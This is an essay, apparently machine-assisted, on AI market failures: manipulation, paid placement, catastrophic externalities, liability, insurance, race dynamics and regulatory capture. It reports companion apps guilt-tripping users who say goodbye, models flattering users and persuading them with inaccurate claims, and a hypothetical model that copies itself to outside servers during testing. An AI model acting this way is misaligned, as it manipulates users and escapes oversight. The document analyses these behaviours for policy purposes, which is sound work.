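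George Akerlof, who described the lemons problem, and Robert Shiller developed the idea in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. They call the result a phishing equilibrium. Akerlof explained to the IMF (2015) that investors look for unusual profits everywhere, including in other people's weaknesses, so somebody will exploit any weakness that is profitable. His example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Once banks could take their business elsewhere after a low rating, strict agencies lost customers, while investors kept trusting the ratings. Shiller told ProMarket that competition makes phishing worse, because a firm with thin profit margins cannot afford to give up tricks its rivals use.

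An honest firm that exposes its rivals' tricks may still not win their customers, as Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and other extras that cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. An honest rival charges $100 with free extras and warns everybody about the first hotel. But a guest who has heard the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, an inconvenience that is as bad for her as losing $10. She is still $10 better off than at the honest hotel, so the warning gains it no customers.

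In the same way, a free chatbot that makes $10 a month per user by steering purchases could keep its users from switching to an honest rival that charges $10 a month, if informed users can ignore the free chatbot's recommendations. The argument is weaker for influence that works even on people who expect it. Someone who knows that a companion app will tempt him at midnight, and that he will give in, has good reason to pay for an app that won't tempt him.

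There are other reasons to doubt that phishing is everywhere. A review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes Akerlof and Shiller for "sweeping claims of omnipresent phishing". *Phorced to phish*, a game-theory paper, argues that a phishing equilibrium can benefit consumers. Some clearly do benefit in the hotel example, where alert guests get a cheap room partly at the expense of careless ones. Shiller sees some hope in online reviews, consumer magazines and business associations, though he warns that companies can manipulate reviews.

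### When better data hurt the customer

A company that knows its customers well can manipulate them, but it can also help them find what suits them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) built a model in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* to show when AI does each.

A platform offers a user one of several products at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and some of the bad ones are "glossy", which means that they hide their faults for a while. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game that attracts players with fine graphics and early wins. The model has these rules:

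- A good product never produces bad news.
- A glossy bad product produces no bad news until its gloss fades, which happens at rate ρ.
- Once the gloss has faded, bad news arrives at rate γ and reveals the product to be bad. A bad product that was never glossy produces bad news at this rate from the start.
- With AI, the platform can tell from similar users' behaviour which products start out glossy. It does not know which of the others are good.
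- The user knows that some products are glossy but doesn't realise that the platform can spot them, so she infers nothing from what it recommends.

If a customer keeps buying a glossy bad product, the gloss takes an average of 1/ρ months to fade, and bad news about the product takes another 1/γ months on average to arrive. With γ = 1, the second wait averages one month.

| Rate at which gloss fades (ρ, per month) | Average time until the buyer finds out | Buyers still unaware after six months |
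|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 10% |
| 0.1 | 11 months | 61% |

To see who gains, suppose a month of a good product is worth $10 to the user and a month of a bad one is worth nothing. Of 100 products, 50 are good and 50 are bad, and half of the bad ones are glossy. She would pay up to $5 for a month of a product picked at random, and in the model the platform charges exactly that, so before AI she breaks even on average.

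With AI, the platform can choose from the 75 products that are not glossy. Two-thirds of these are good, so she gets an expected $6.67 of value for her $5. If it chooses a glossy one instead, she gets nothing. Worse, she takes the absence of bad news as a good sign, so if ρ = 0.1, she will pay $6.00 after one month without bad news and $6.97 after three.

If gloss fades quickly, glossy products soon disappoint the customer and the platform earns more by recommending products without gloss, so AI benefits both the customer and the platform. If gloss lasts, a glossy product is safer for the platform to sell over the next few months, because a third of the other products are bad and the customer would usually notice within weeks. The platform then earns more than it did before AI, but the customer loses more than the platform gains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the first result holds when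 ρ, the rate at which gloss fades, is high enough, and the second when it is low enough. The switching point depends partly on how much the platform prefers profits now to profits later.

When gloss lasts, adding products makes the loss worse, provided that the products look about equally promising to her and the platform already has enough of them. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product to push rises from 44% with two products to 94% with ten.

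The harm depends on the user's naivety. A fully rational user could treat any recommendation other than her own first choice as a trick, and the platform could not then use what it knows. She would be safe from manipulation but would also miss helpful recommendations. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether real users will learn to be this wary.

### Does the model fit a chatbot?

The model describes platforms that choose which products to recommend, such as app stores and shopping sites. It applies to a chatbot only if the developer earns more when users buy certain things or keep talking, and the system can predict what will appeal to a particular user for longer than its quality justifies. Users must also take the chatbot's advice at face value and learn about quality mainly from their own slow experience. That fits someone choosing a diet plan better than someone choosing a printer,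 who can read reviews or ask a second chatbot.

Unlike the platform in the model, a chatbot could respond to a user's complaint about a product by explaining the fault away, which would make bad news arrive more slowly. It could equally help the user test the product on the first day. The model has only one platform, so it doesn't show that competition fails to stop manipulation. That claim rests on the phishing argument and on Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example.

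### Can AI change what people think?

Most of the careful experiments concern opinions rather than purchases. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated social and political questions with either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

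Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study the same year, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personal information added less than one percentage point to the effect, while training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%. The most persuasive version shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, largely by filling its answers with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. Because this study is larger, it is the better guide on personal targeting, and it suggests that fears about chatbots finding each person's weaknesses are exaggerated, at least for politics. But a sales assistant with years of someone's messages would know far more about that person than these models did.

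Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,200 Americans a quiz with money at stake, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into particular answers. Claude succeeded 68% of the time and the humans 60%. Claude raised people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones.

AI can also correct false beliefs that people have held for years. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo weakened 2,190 people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In later experiments, they found that a model could strengthen such beliefs about as effectively when told to. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. All these experiments used models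 that developers have since surpassed, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

### Can AI change what people buy?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment with about 400 people in each group, judging by the standard errors. The researchers picked one in five products at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have taken a sponsored one 20% of the time. When a chatbot merely listed the sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants chose one, which was not significantly more than with an ordinary search page.

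Active persuasion had a far larger effect. Even when the products carried a "Sponsored" label and participants knew that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% chose a sponsored product. That was only slightly below the share without the warning, so disclosure did little to protect participants.

The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored products were no better on average than the rest. The chatbot changed what people chose without leading them to better products. The harm to each buyer may have been small if the products were close substitutes. It would be larger for a loan or an insurance policy, where the company that pays most for promotion may offer the worst terms.

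Records of real conversations cannot show how often this happens. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) notes that counting advice in such records answers a different question from an experiment. A record can show that an assistant praised a product and that the user decided to buy it, but not what the user would have bought otherwise.

### Guilt and flattery

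*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A GPT model posed as a human user, chatted briefly with each app and then said it was leaving. Well over a third of the 1,200 replies (200 per app) used one of six tactics to keep the user talking, such as implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinting at something the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye.

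The same project tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid them. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, never used the tactics in the audit, so competition had evidently not forced every company to adopt them, though the more popular apps did.

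It is less clear that companion chatbots leave people worse off. In a study published in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. The version made little difference to how lonely people felt. Heavier users were lonelier at the end, but people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Other experiments found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely for a while.

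Flattery can survive competition because people enjoy it and may never learn what it kept from them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or hurting someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers made participants surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to make up. Yet participants rated those answers better and said they were more likely to use the flattering model again. A developer that trained its model to be franker would therefore risk losing customers.

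Customers punish flattery when it is obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users mocked it for praising absurd ideas. The company admitted it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Its reputation suffered because millions of people could see the fault at once. They could not do that with a slight bias in the advice each of them receives privately.

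### Who pays the assistant?

A developer's motive to manipulate depends on how it makes money. Suppose each chatbot reply costs the developer one cent to generate. If users pay a flat monthly fee, keeping a user chatting for another 60 replies costs the developer 60 cents. If advertisers pay two cents per reply instead, the same 60 replies earn it a net 60 cents. A subscription does not remove the motive entirely, because a user who has come to depend on a chatbot is more likely to renew.

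OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and ran television commercials mocking the idea. Anthropic's use of restraint as a selling point is some evidence against the phishing equilibrium. However, Anthropic makes much of its money from businesses, which can pay for a product that many consumers expect to get for free.

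OpenAI's promise rules out the kind of persuasion that worked in the shopping experiment and allows the kind of placement that had little effect. Outsiders would struggle to check whether the company is keeping that promise. If advertisers paid for a small bias in the answers, no single conversation would reveal it, and researchers would have to compare thousands of conversations to detect it.

Agents that make purchases can affect spending without influencing the customer. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts users connect. If such an agent picked a worse product because the seller paid a commission, it would be more like a broker taking a kickback, which is a problem of hidden information.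 It would not be exploiting a weakness in the user's reasoning, since the user did no reasoning about the purchase.

Sellers can also target the agent. Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a simulated online store. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, but a product's position on the page strongly affected their choices, and small changes to its description could win a seller much more business.

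A loyal agent could solve the problem that Gabaix and Laibson describe. It could compare full prices, decline the extras and cancel unwanted subscriptions with almost no effort from the user. If every hotel guest had one, the first hotel would earn nothing from extras and have to charge $100 for the room, like its honest rival. So buying agents could greatly reduce or greatly increase manipulation, depending on whether their income comes from users or sellers.

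### Which wants measure a customer's welfare?

The glossiness model gives each product a fixed quality, so it avoids the hard problem that a chatbot can change what its users want. Tom used to value his companion chatbot at $50 a month only on bad evenings. Suppose that after six months of well-timed messages he sincerely values it that highly at any hour. The service is worth more than it costs to provide if we judge by his new wants, but not if we judge by what he used to want on a quiet afternoon.

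Economists usually measure welfare by what people choose, but that measure can miss a harm when the seller has shaped the choice, as here. Judging by Tom's original wants could instead count a harmless change in his wants as a loss. Someone who takes a music course may come to love concerts that once bored her, and few people would say the course harmed her.

A more promising test is to ask people again once they know what influenced them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants chose between keeping their product and taking cash, and could change their minds after learning which products were sponsored. This kind of test can detect regret about a single purchase. It works less well for a habit of several months, because the influence has shaped the person answering.

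Even fully informed choices can be a poor measure of how much a product benefits people. The American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview describes research on college students who wanted $50 or $100 to stay off social media for a month. Many of them would have paid to leave if everybody in their group left too. They used social media because they feared being left out, so the amount they wanted for giving it up overstated what it added to their lives. AI companions may not have this effect, since people mostly use them alone.

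The case for calling something a market failure is strongest when all these measures agree. Tom subscribes to a service that he dislikes but cannot work out how to cancel, which is a loss by his old wants, his new wants and his informed judgement. His attachment to the companion is a loss by only some of these measures, and data about his behaviour is not enough to choose between them.

### What the law forbids

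Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative AI, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it has a similar test of harm.

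The bans cover practices that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so they can apply to systems that learned their tactics without anyone intending it. The requirement of significant harm excludes most ordinary selling. It would probably also exclude Tom's $50 a month, unless the regulator could show serious psychological damage. It is unclear whether loneliness alone counts as a social situation under the second ban.

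Consumer-protection law has a lower threshold. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The evidence was fairly simple because investigators could count the clicks, but it would be harder to prove that a private conversation wore down someone's judgement.

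Legislators have struggled to write rules for that kind of influence. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires precautions against suicide and some reminders that the user is talking to a machine. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but lawmakers removed that part.

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, supports a moral right against manipulation but worries that a general legal right would be too vague and broad. He would start by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. A ban on replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye could be similarly specific, and regulators could test compliance by repeating the six-app audit.

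Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the data that platforms collect, telling users more about how it is used, and helping new platforms enter the market. In their model, a platform needs the data to identify glossy products, whether to push them or to steer users away from them, so limiting data would hurt users where gloss fades quickly. The shopping experiment suggests that telling users more is unlikely to be enough. New platforms would help if they could credibly commit to different policies, which is easier when somebody independent can check that they follow them.

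Regulators could also change how assistants earn money, so that they would not need to identify manipulation in each conversation. Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commissions on the investment products they recommend to ordinary savers, who now pay for the advice themselves. The rule removed a reason to recommend the wrong product, but some people with small savings then found advice too expensive. A similar rule for AI assistants would probably lead some developers to charge for services they now give away.

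## Do these three failures cover harm to people outside the market?

Hidden quality, market power and manipulation all concern what happens between a seller and its customers, so they don't cover harm to people outside the market. Suppose criminals buy access to an AI model at a competitive price, knowing what it can do and without being tricked, then use it to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. None of the three failures has occurred, yet the hospital is harmed, and it may never have dealt with the developer. An accident may not involve customers at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

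Harms to people outside the market are externalities, like the time Vic lost to Tom's false payment demands. But an attack or accident can do far more damage, and the amount of damage affects the choice of remedy.

### Why better markets do not protect outsiders

Fixing the other failures can make the harm to outsiders worse. Accurate test scores would help criminals as well as honest customers choose the most capable model, and competition would make it cheaper. In the earlier subscription example, a monopolist sold 40 subscriptions at $60, while competing developers sold 80 at $20. If each subscription also does $40 of harm to outsiders, then under competition buyers gain $3,200 and outsiders lose $3,200, so there is no net gain. Under the monopoly, buyers and seller gain $2,400 and outsiders lose $1,600, which leaves $800. This happens to be the best possible result, because each subscription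 costs society $60 once the harm is included, and exactly 40 buyers value one at that much or more.

Customers have little reason to press AI developers to be cautious. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, uses the example of a noisy bakery. Everybody in town might prefer quieter bakeries, but one purchase makes no noticeable difference to the noise, so shoppers choose the cheaper, noisier bakery. Tom's subscription likewise has almost no effect on whether a developer causes a disaster.

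Harm to people outside the market becomes harder to control as it spreads over distance and time. A city government can limit a bakery's smoke, but controlling pollution that crosses borders requires several governments to agree, and politicians gain little from preventing harm that is decades away. The essay treats AI as an extreme case because people also disagree about whether the danger is real and when it would arrive.

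### When a disaster would cost more than the company is worth

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does to strangers, and a company that expects to pay in full has good reason to be careful. This incentive weakens when the company is "judgment-proof", meaning that the harm exceeds everything it owns.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, including its expected future profits, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but the developer's expected liability by at most $0.25 billion, so the developer would decline it.

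A developer would have to be worth $200 billion to break even on the precaution. A developer worth $1 trillion would buy it but would refuse any similar precaution that cost more than $5 billion, even though society would gain from one costing up to $50 billion. The $1 billion precaution would benefit society even if the original risk were much lower than 1%, as long as it was above 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

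The assumed size of the disaster matters more. Trout asked whether developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many startups could not. Trout concluded that limited assets were not the main reason developers take too little care. The example is consistent with this, since a company worth $50 billion could pay $20 billion. Limited assets become the main problem when the harm reaches trillions of dollars.

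### A tax equal to the harm

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders. If Tom's payment demands cost Vic $45, a $45 tax would exceed the $40 that Tom and Mara gain, so they would give up the trade. If they gained $60, they would pay the tax and keep trading, and society would be $15 better off.

The right tax depends on how much competition there is. In the subscription example, a $40 tax on competing developers would raise the price to $60 and cut sales from 80 to the ideal 40. The same tax on the monopolist, which already sells 40, would cut its sales to 20 and reduce the total gain from $800 to $600. The economist James Buchanan warned in 1969 that corrective taxes on monopolies could backfire in this way.

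If the government taxes expected harm in advance, a developer's limited assets matter less. The developer with $50 billion in assets would owe $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so it would gain by spending $1 billion on the precaution. It would then release the model only if customers would pay enough to cover the remaining tax.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include catastrophic risk in their survey of AI's harms to third parties. They point out that the US Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while opponents can often block other bills that lack a larger majority. They acknowledge that harms can be hard to measure, and the chance of a disaster that has never happened is especially hard to measure.

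### Why a testing rule can beat a tax

Developers and regulators may disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows how this disagreement undermines taxes. Its economic model has two periods and a single developer, which is more optimistic than the rest of society. The developer can release its product to everybody at once or test it on a sample of users first. A larger sample is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful.

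Suppose, as a simplified example, that an AI system is worth $100 million to its users in each period, and the developer collects all of it. The system is either harmless or does $1 billion of harm to outsiders in each period of full use. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks 5%.

If the developer has to pay for actual damage afterwards, it expects to pay $50 million and releases the system to everybody immediately. The regulator estimates the expected harm at $200 million, in which case society loses $100 million in the first period.

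If the regulator instead charges a tax in advance for the harm it expects, the developer tests first, but on too many people. Suppose the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of users in the test. The regulator would test on 16% of users, which gives a 40% chance of learning the truth. The developer would test on nearly 23%, because it is more confident than the regulator that good results will let it sell the system later. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew the developer's beliefs, but developers have reason to feign pessimism because it would lower their tax.

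The developer's limited assets make this mistake much worse. If it can never pay more tax than it earns from sales, exposing more people costs it nothing extra, so it "tests" the system on everybody.

| Policy | Users exposed in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for actual damage | 100% | −$20 million |
| Tax on expected harm, paid in full | 23% | $15.4 million |
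| Tax on expected harm, capped at revenue | 100% | −$20 million |
| Limited test, then approval or withdrawal | 16% | $16 million |

The last row shows the rule Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. In the first stage, the regulator either clears a system for release or limits it to a test of a set size. In the second, it uses the test results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, and the rule works even if the developer could not pay for the damage. Britain's financial regulator introduced similar trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied them.

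In this example, a tax paid in full works almost as well as the rule, so disagreement about risk is not a strong reason to reject taxes. The developer's inability to pay is a much stronger reason.

The rule's assumptions fit catastrophic risk poorly. The rule requires that the first release be reversible, but nobody can recall downloaded weights or undo a disaster that happens during the test. A sample of ordinary users may also not include the one person in a million who would build a weapon. Attacks by hired experts are better suited to finding that danger, and Guerreiro and colleagues count them as a form of testing. And if the regulator badly misjudges the risk, it will set the wrong limit.

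### When is slower adoption better?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, under these assumptions:

- The new technology makes output grow faster than the old one does.
- It may or may not lead to a disaster, and people become more confident that it won't as time passes without one.
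- They learn this equally fast however many industries use the technology.
- After a disaster, some industries cannot go back to the old technology.
- A more capable technology does more damage.

Waiting is valuable because an industry that has not yet switched to the technology cannot get stuck with it. For illustration, they assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would occur after 20 years on average, and a 50% chance that an industry using the technology gets stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The table applies their formula to technologies that add 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to annual growth of 2%.

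| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Industries that should have switched (0.6 points) | Industries that should have switched (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The more productive technology should eventually spread more slowly because its potential damage grows faster too, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come. This holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's output. In industries where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner.

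Companies switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax across industries would slow them down, but it could not change the order in which they switch, and the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. For example, AI disinformation could make money for social media companies while damaging democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform tax works better when combined with a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses.

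The case for delay depends heavily on how people learn about harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better if people discover harms by using AI, especially if they can reverse the adoption. This fits bookkeeping errors, which soon come to light and do limited damage, but it fits an engineered pandemic badly, because the first one could kill millions of people.

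### What compulsory insurance could do

A government could also require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. An insurer can charge careless customers more, or refuse to cover them. But people with insurance may take less care, because the insurer will pay. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only where something already makes companies too careless.

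Trout finds little evidence of this for ordinary product accidents, where the victims are customers. A developer whose model invents facts loses business, and insurers have begun to cover such errors.

For catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, the analysis finds several strong distortions. Developers are racing for market share, and their rivals can benefit from any safety research they pay for. Developers also share a reputation, so a careless company can rely on the caution of others. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. The evidence is mostly indirect and includes reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

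Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance, covering only specific catastrophic risks. Developers could not buy this insurance from their own subsidiaries. Ideally they would jointly own a single insurer, which would have good reason to fund safety research that protects them all. American nuclear operators have formed a mutual insurer of this kind.

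Premiums alone would not change the decision in the $10 trillion example. With $20 billion of cover, the developer and its insurer could together lose at most $70 billion. Halving the 1% risk would save them an expected $0.35 billion, less than the $1 billion cost. Insurers might still demand precautions against smaller disasters that also make larger ones less likely. Deliberate attacks remain unaddressed because Trout considers only accidents.

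### Why fear of disaster may not stop a race

In the earlier testing example, two developers released untested models although each would have earned more if both had waited. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the prospect of a disaster that would also hit the developers may not give them a reason to stop.

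Suppose two rivals can each deploy a powerful AI system. Deployment costs $50 billion and brings in $100 billion if the system works, but there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs each rival $10 trillion. The first to deploy expects to earn $99 billion, spend $50 billion and suffer $100 billion in harm, for a net loss of $51 billion. The other earns nothing and still expects $100 billion in harm, so going first is $49 billion better than going second. If the disaster were twice as costly, both would expect to lose another $100 billion, and the difference would still be $49 billion.

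Rivals have even more reason to hurry if each believes it is the more careful one. If one thinks its own system has a 1% risk of disaster and the other's has 2%, it expects to prevent $100 billion of harm to itself by going first. A worse disaster would then make it more eager to deploy. Tan is thinking mainly of rival countries but applies the reasoning to companies too.

The argument assumes that somebody will deploy. If each rival were sure the other would hold back, neither would deploy, since losing nothing is better than losing $51 billion. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which such restraint can last, but replies that it describes the choice before a race begins. Even during a race, restraint could be possible if rivals could reliably check on each other.

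Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, giving the runner-up a quarter of the earnings would remove the advantage of going first. Tan also proposes liability to deter unsafe deployment. But a company with limited assets would have to post the money beforehand, and none could post enough to cover a $10 trillion loss.

### How far one country's rules can reach

A rule that applied to every developer could stop the race, but no government has authority over all of them. Governments may also ignore harm to foreigners. If a country would bear a quarter of the $10 trillion loss, the $1 billion precaution would save it $12.5 billion, so it should require the precaution even if it cares only about its own people. A country that would bear 0.5% of the loss would save only $0.25 billion, the same amount as the developer, so it has no self-interested reason to require the precaution.

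Large countries therefore have good reason to act alone, although developers may try to escape their rules. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. Rules on what developers can sell in a large market are harder to avoid, because developers want the customers there. But these rules do not stop a criminal abroad from attacking that country with a model never sold there. Guerreiro and colleagues study regulation in a single country, and note that dealing with harm across borders requires international cooperation.

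### Can the three-part case support rules on catastrophic risk?

The three-part case alone cannot justify these rules. A developer could be open with its customers, face strong competition and manipulate nobody, and still decline the $1 billion precaution. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, which is the usual remedy for hidden quality. But most victims of the disasters the law covers would probably not be the developer's customers, so part of its justification must be harm to people outside the market.

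Legislators can add that justification and still rely on economics, because official lists of market failures include externalities along with market power and hidden information. The three original failures still matter, because regulators cannot estimate harm to outsiders well if developers hide the evidence. But the argument then depends on the probability of events that have never happened. In the example, the $1 billion precaution is well worth its cost if the risk is one in 100, but a legislator who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 should reject it.

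## Does a market failure show that government should step in?

A legislator who puts the risk of a disaster at one in 100 still has to ask whether a real agency would enforce the $1 billion precaution well. The agency might misjudge the risk, act too late, or adopt a rule that mainly keeps out new competitors. Economists call it government failure when an intervention leads to a worse outcome than an available alternative, including doing nothing.

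### Comparing real markets with real governments

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected to economists who judge real markets against an ideal, a mistake economists now call the nirvana fallacy. His main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private companies would invest too little in invention and concluded that government or some other body not run for profit should pay for research. Demsetz replied that nobody can look only at the market and tell whether government would do better. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from a free-market think tank, compares someone who tries to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and then awards the prize to the other.

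In the earlier testing example, no developer spent $4 a month per customer on tests that would save the customer $12, so the market wasted $8. Suppose a rule makes every developer test, but inspections and paperwork cost another $5 per customer. The rule leaves people $3 better off than they were without it, though this is well short of the ideal $8. If inspections and paperwork cost $9, the rule leaves people $1 worse off.

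Demsetz divided the fallacy into three:

- The grass is always greener: assuming that government will solve a problem without examining how it would do so.
- The free lunch: ignoring what the remedy costs. If checking an assistant's safety costs $15 a month per customer and prevents $12 of losses, leaving it unchecked is not wasteful.
- People could be different: blaming markets for traits that people also take into government, such as a dislike of risk.

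Demsetz's argument applies equally to opponents of regulation, and he did not claim that markets always win the comparison. Listing the failures of government agencies does not show that an unregulated market does better. The Fraser Institute comes close to this mistake when it treats the absence of certain markets for sharing risk as a success, because it says markets weed out whatever costs more than it is worth. The same chapter mentions an options exchange that opened in Chicago in 1973, so a market may have been missing when Demsetz wrote only because nobody had organised it yet.

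### How rules come to serve the companies they restrain

Two years after Demsetz's paper, Stigler (1971) explained in *The theory of economic regulation* why governments so often fall short. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with him.

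His explanation is that the people who pay for such rules, like the monopolist's customers in the earlier lobbying example, each lose too little to fight back. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 per American. The oil companies had billions at stake, so they could justify giving politicians money, staff and votes. Politicians who opposed them would make a powerful enemy and win little gratitude from anyone else.

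Companies often prefer such protection to cash, because new companies could enter the industry and claim part of any subsidy. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter. The agency that regulated US airlines had not let in any new major airline since 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they carried grew greatly.

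His statistical evidence is weaker than his examples. In one test, he tried to explain why some states had stricter weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened railways less, as his theory predicts. But they were also looser where roads were better, as they would be if governments only wanted to protect their roads. In another test, on the licensing of occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

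ProMarket has published criticism that Stigler overclaimed. Its collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, defends a milder version of it. Even useful safety rules can favour large firms. Proving that a drug is safe costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, and many small American banks closed under the rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

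Stigler also observed that small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market, which fits poorly with the usual fear about AI. The oil quotas gave the smallest refineries import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Startups may likewise win exemptions that have little to do with how dangerous their models are.

### Why expertise makes capture likelier in AI

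A regulator can be captured without anybody taking a bribe. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists common routes to capture: gaps in expertise, staff who move between government and industry, and the power to set the agenda.

Suppose a regulator wants to test whether AI assistants leak customers' data. A large developer already runs one test for this. A different test would catch twice as many leaks but would cost the developer $5 million. The developer's engineers sincerely recommend the test they know, and no official has the experience to suggest the other. The law ends up requiring what the developer was already doing, while a new competitor has to build the same test from scratch.

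Regulators could ask outsiders for advice, but in AI many outsiders have ties to the developers. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that former employees of the developers founded many of the leading independent testing groups and make up much of their staff. Many of them probably still own shares in their old companies. The groups also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to models, as METR acknowledged when it criticised Anthropic's redactions.

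### The charge against Anthropic

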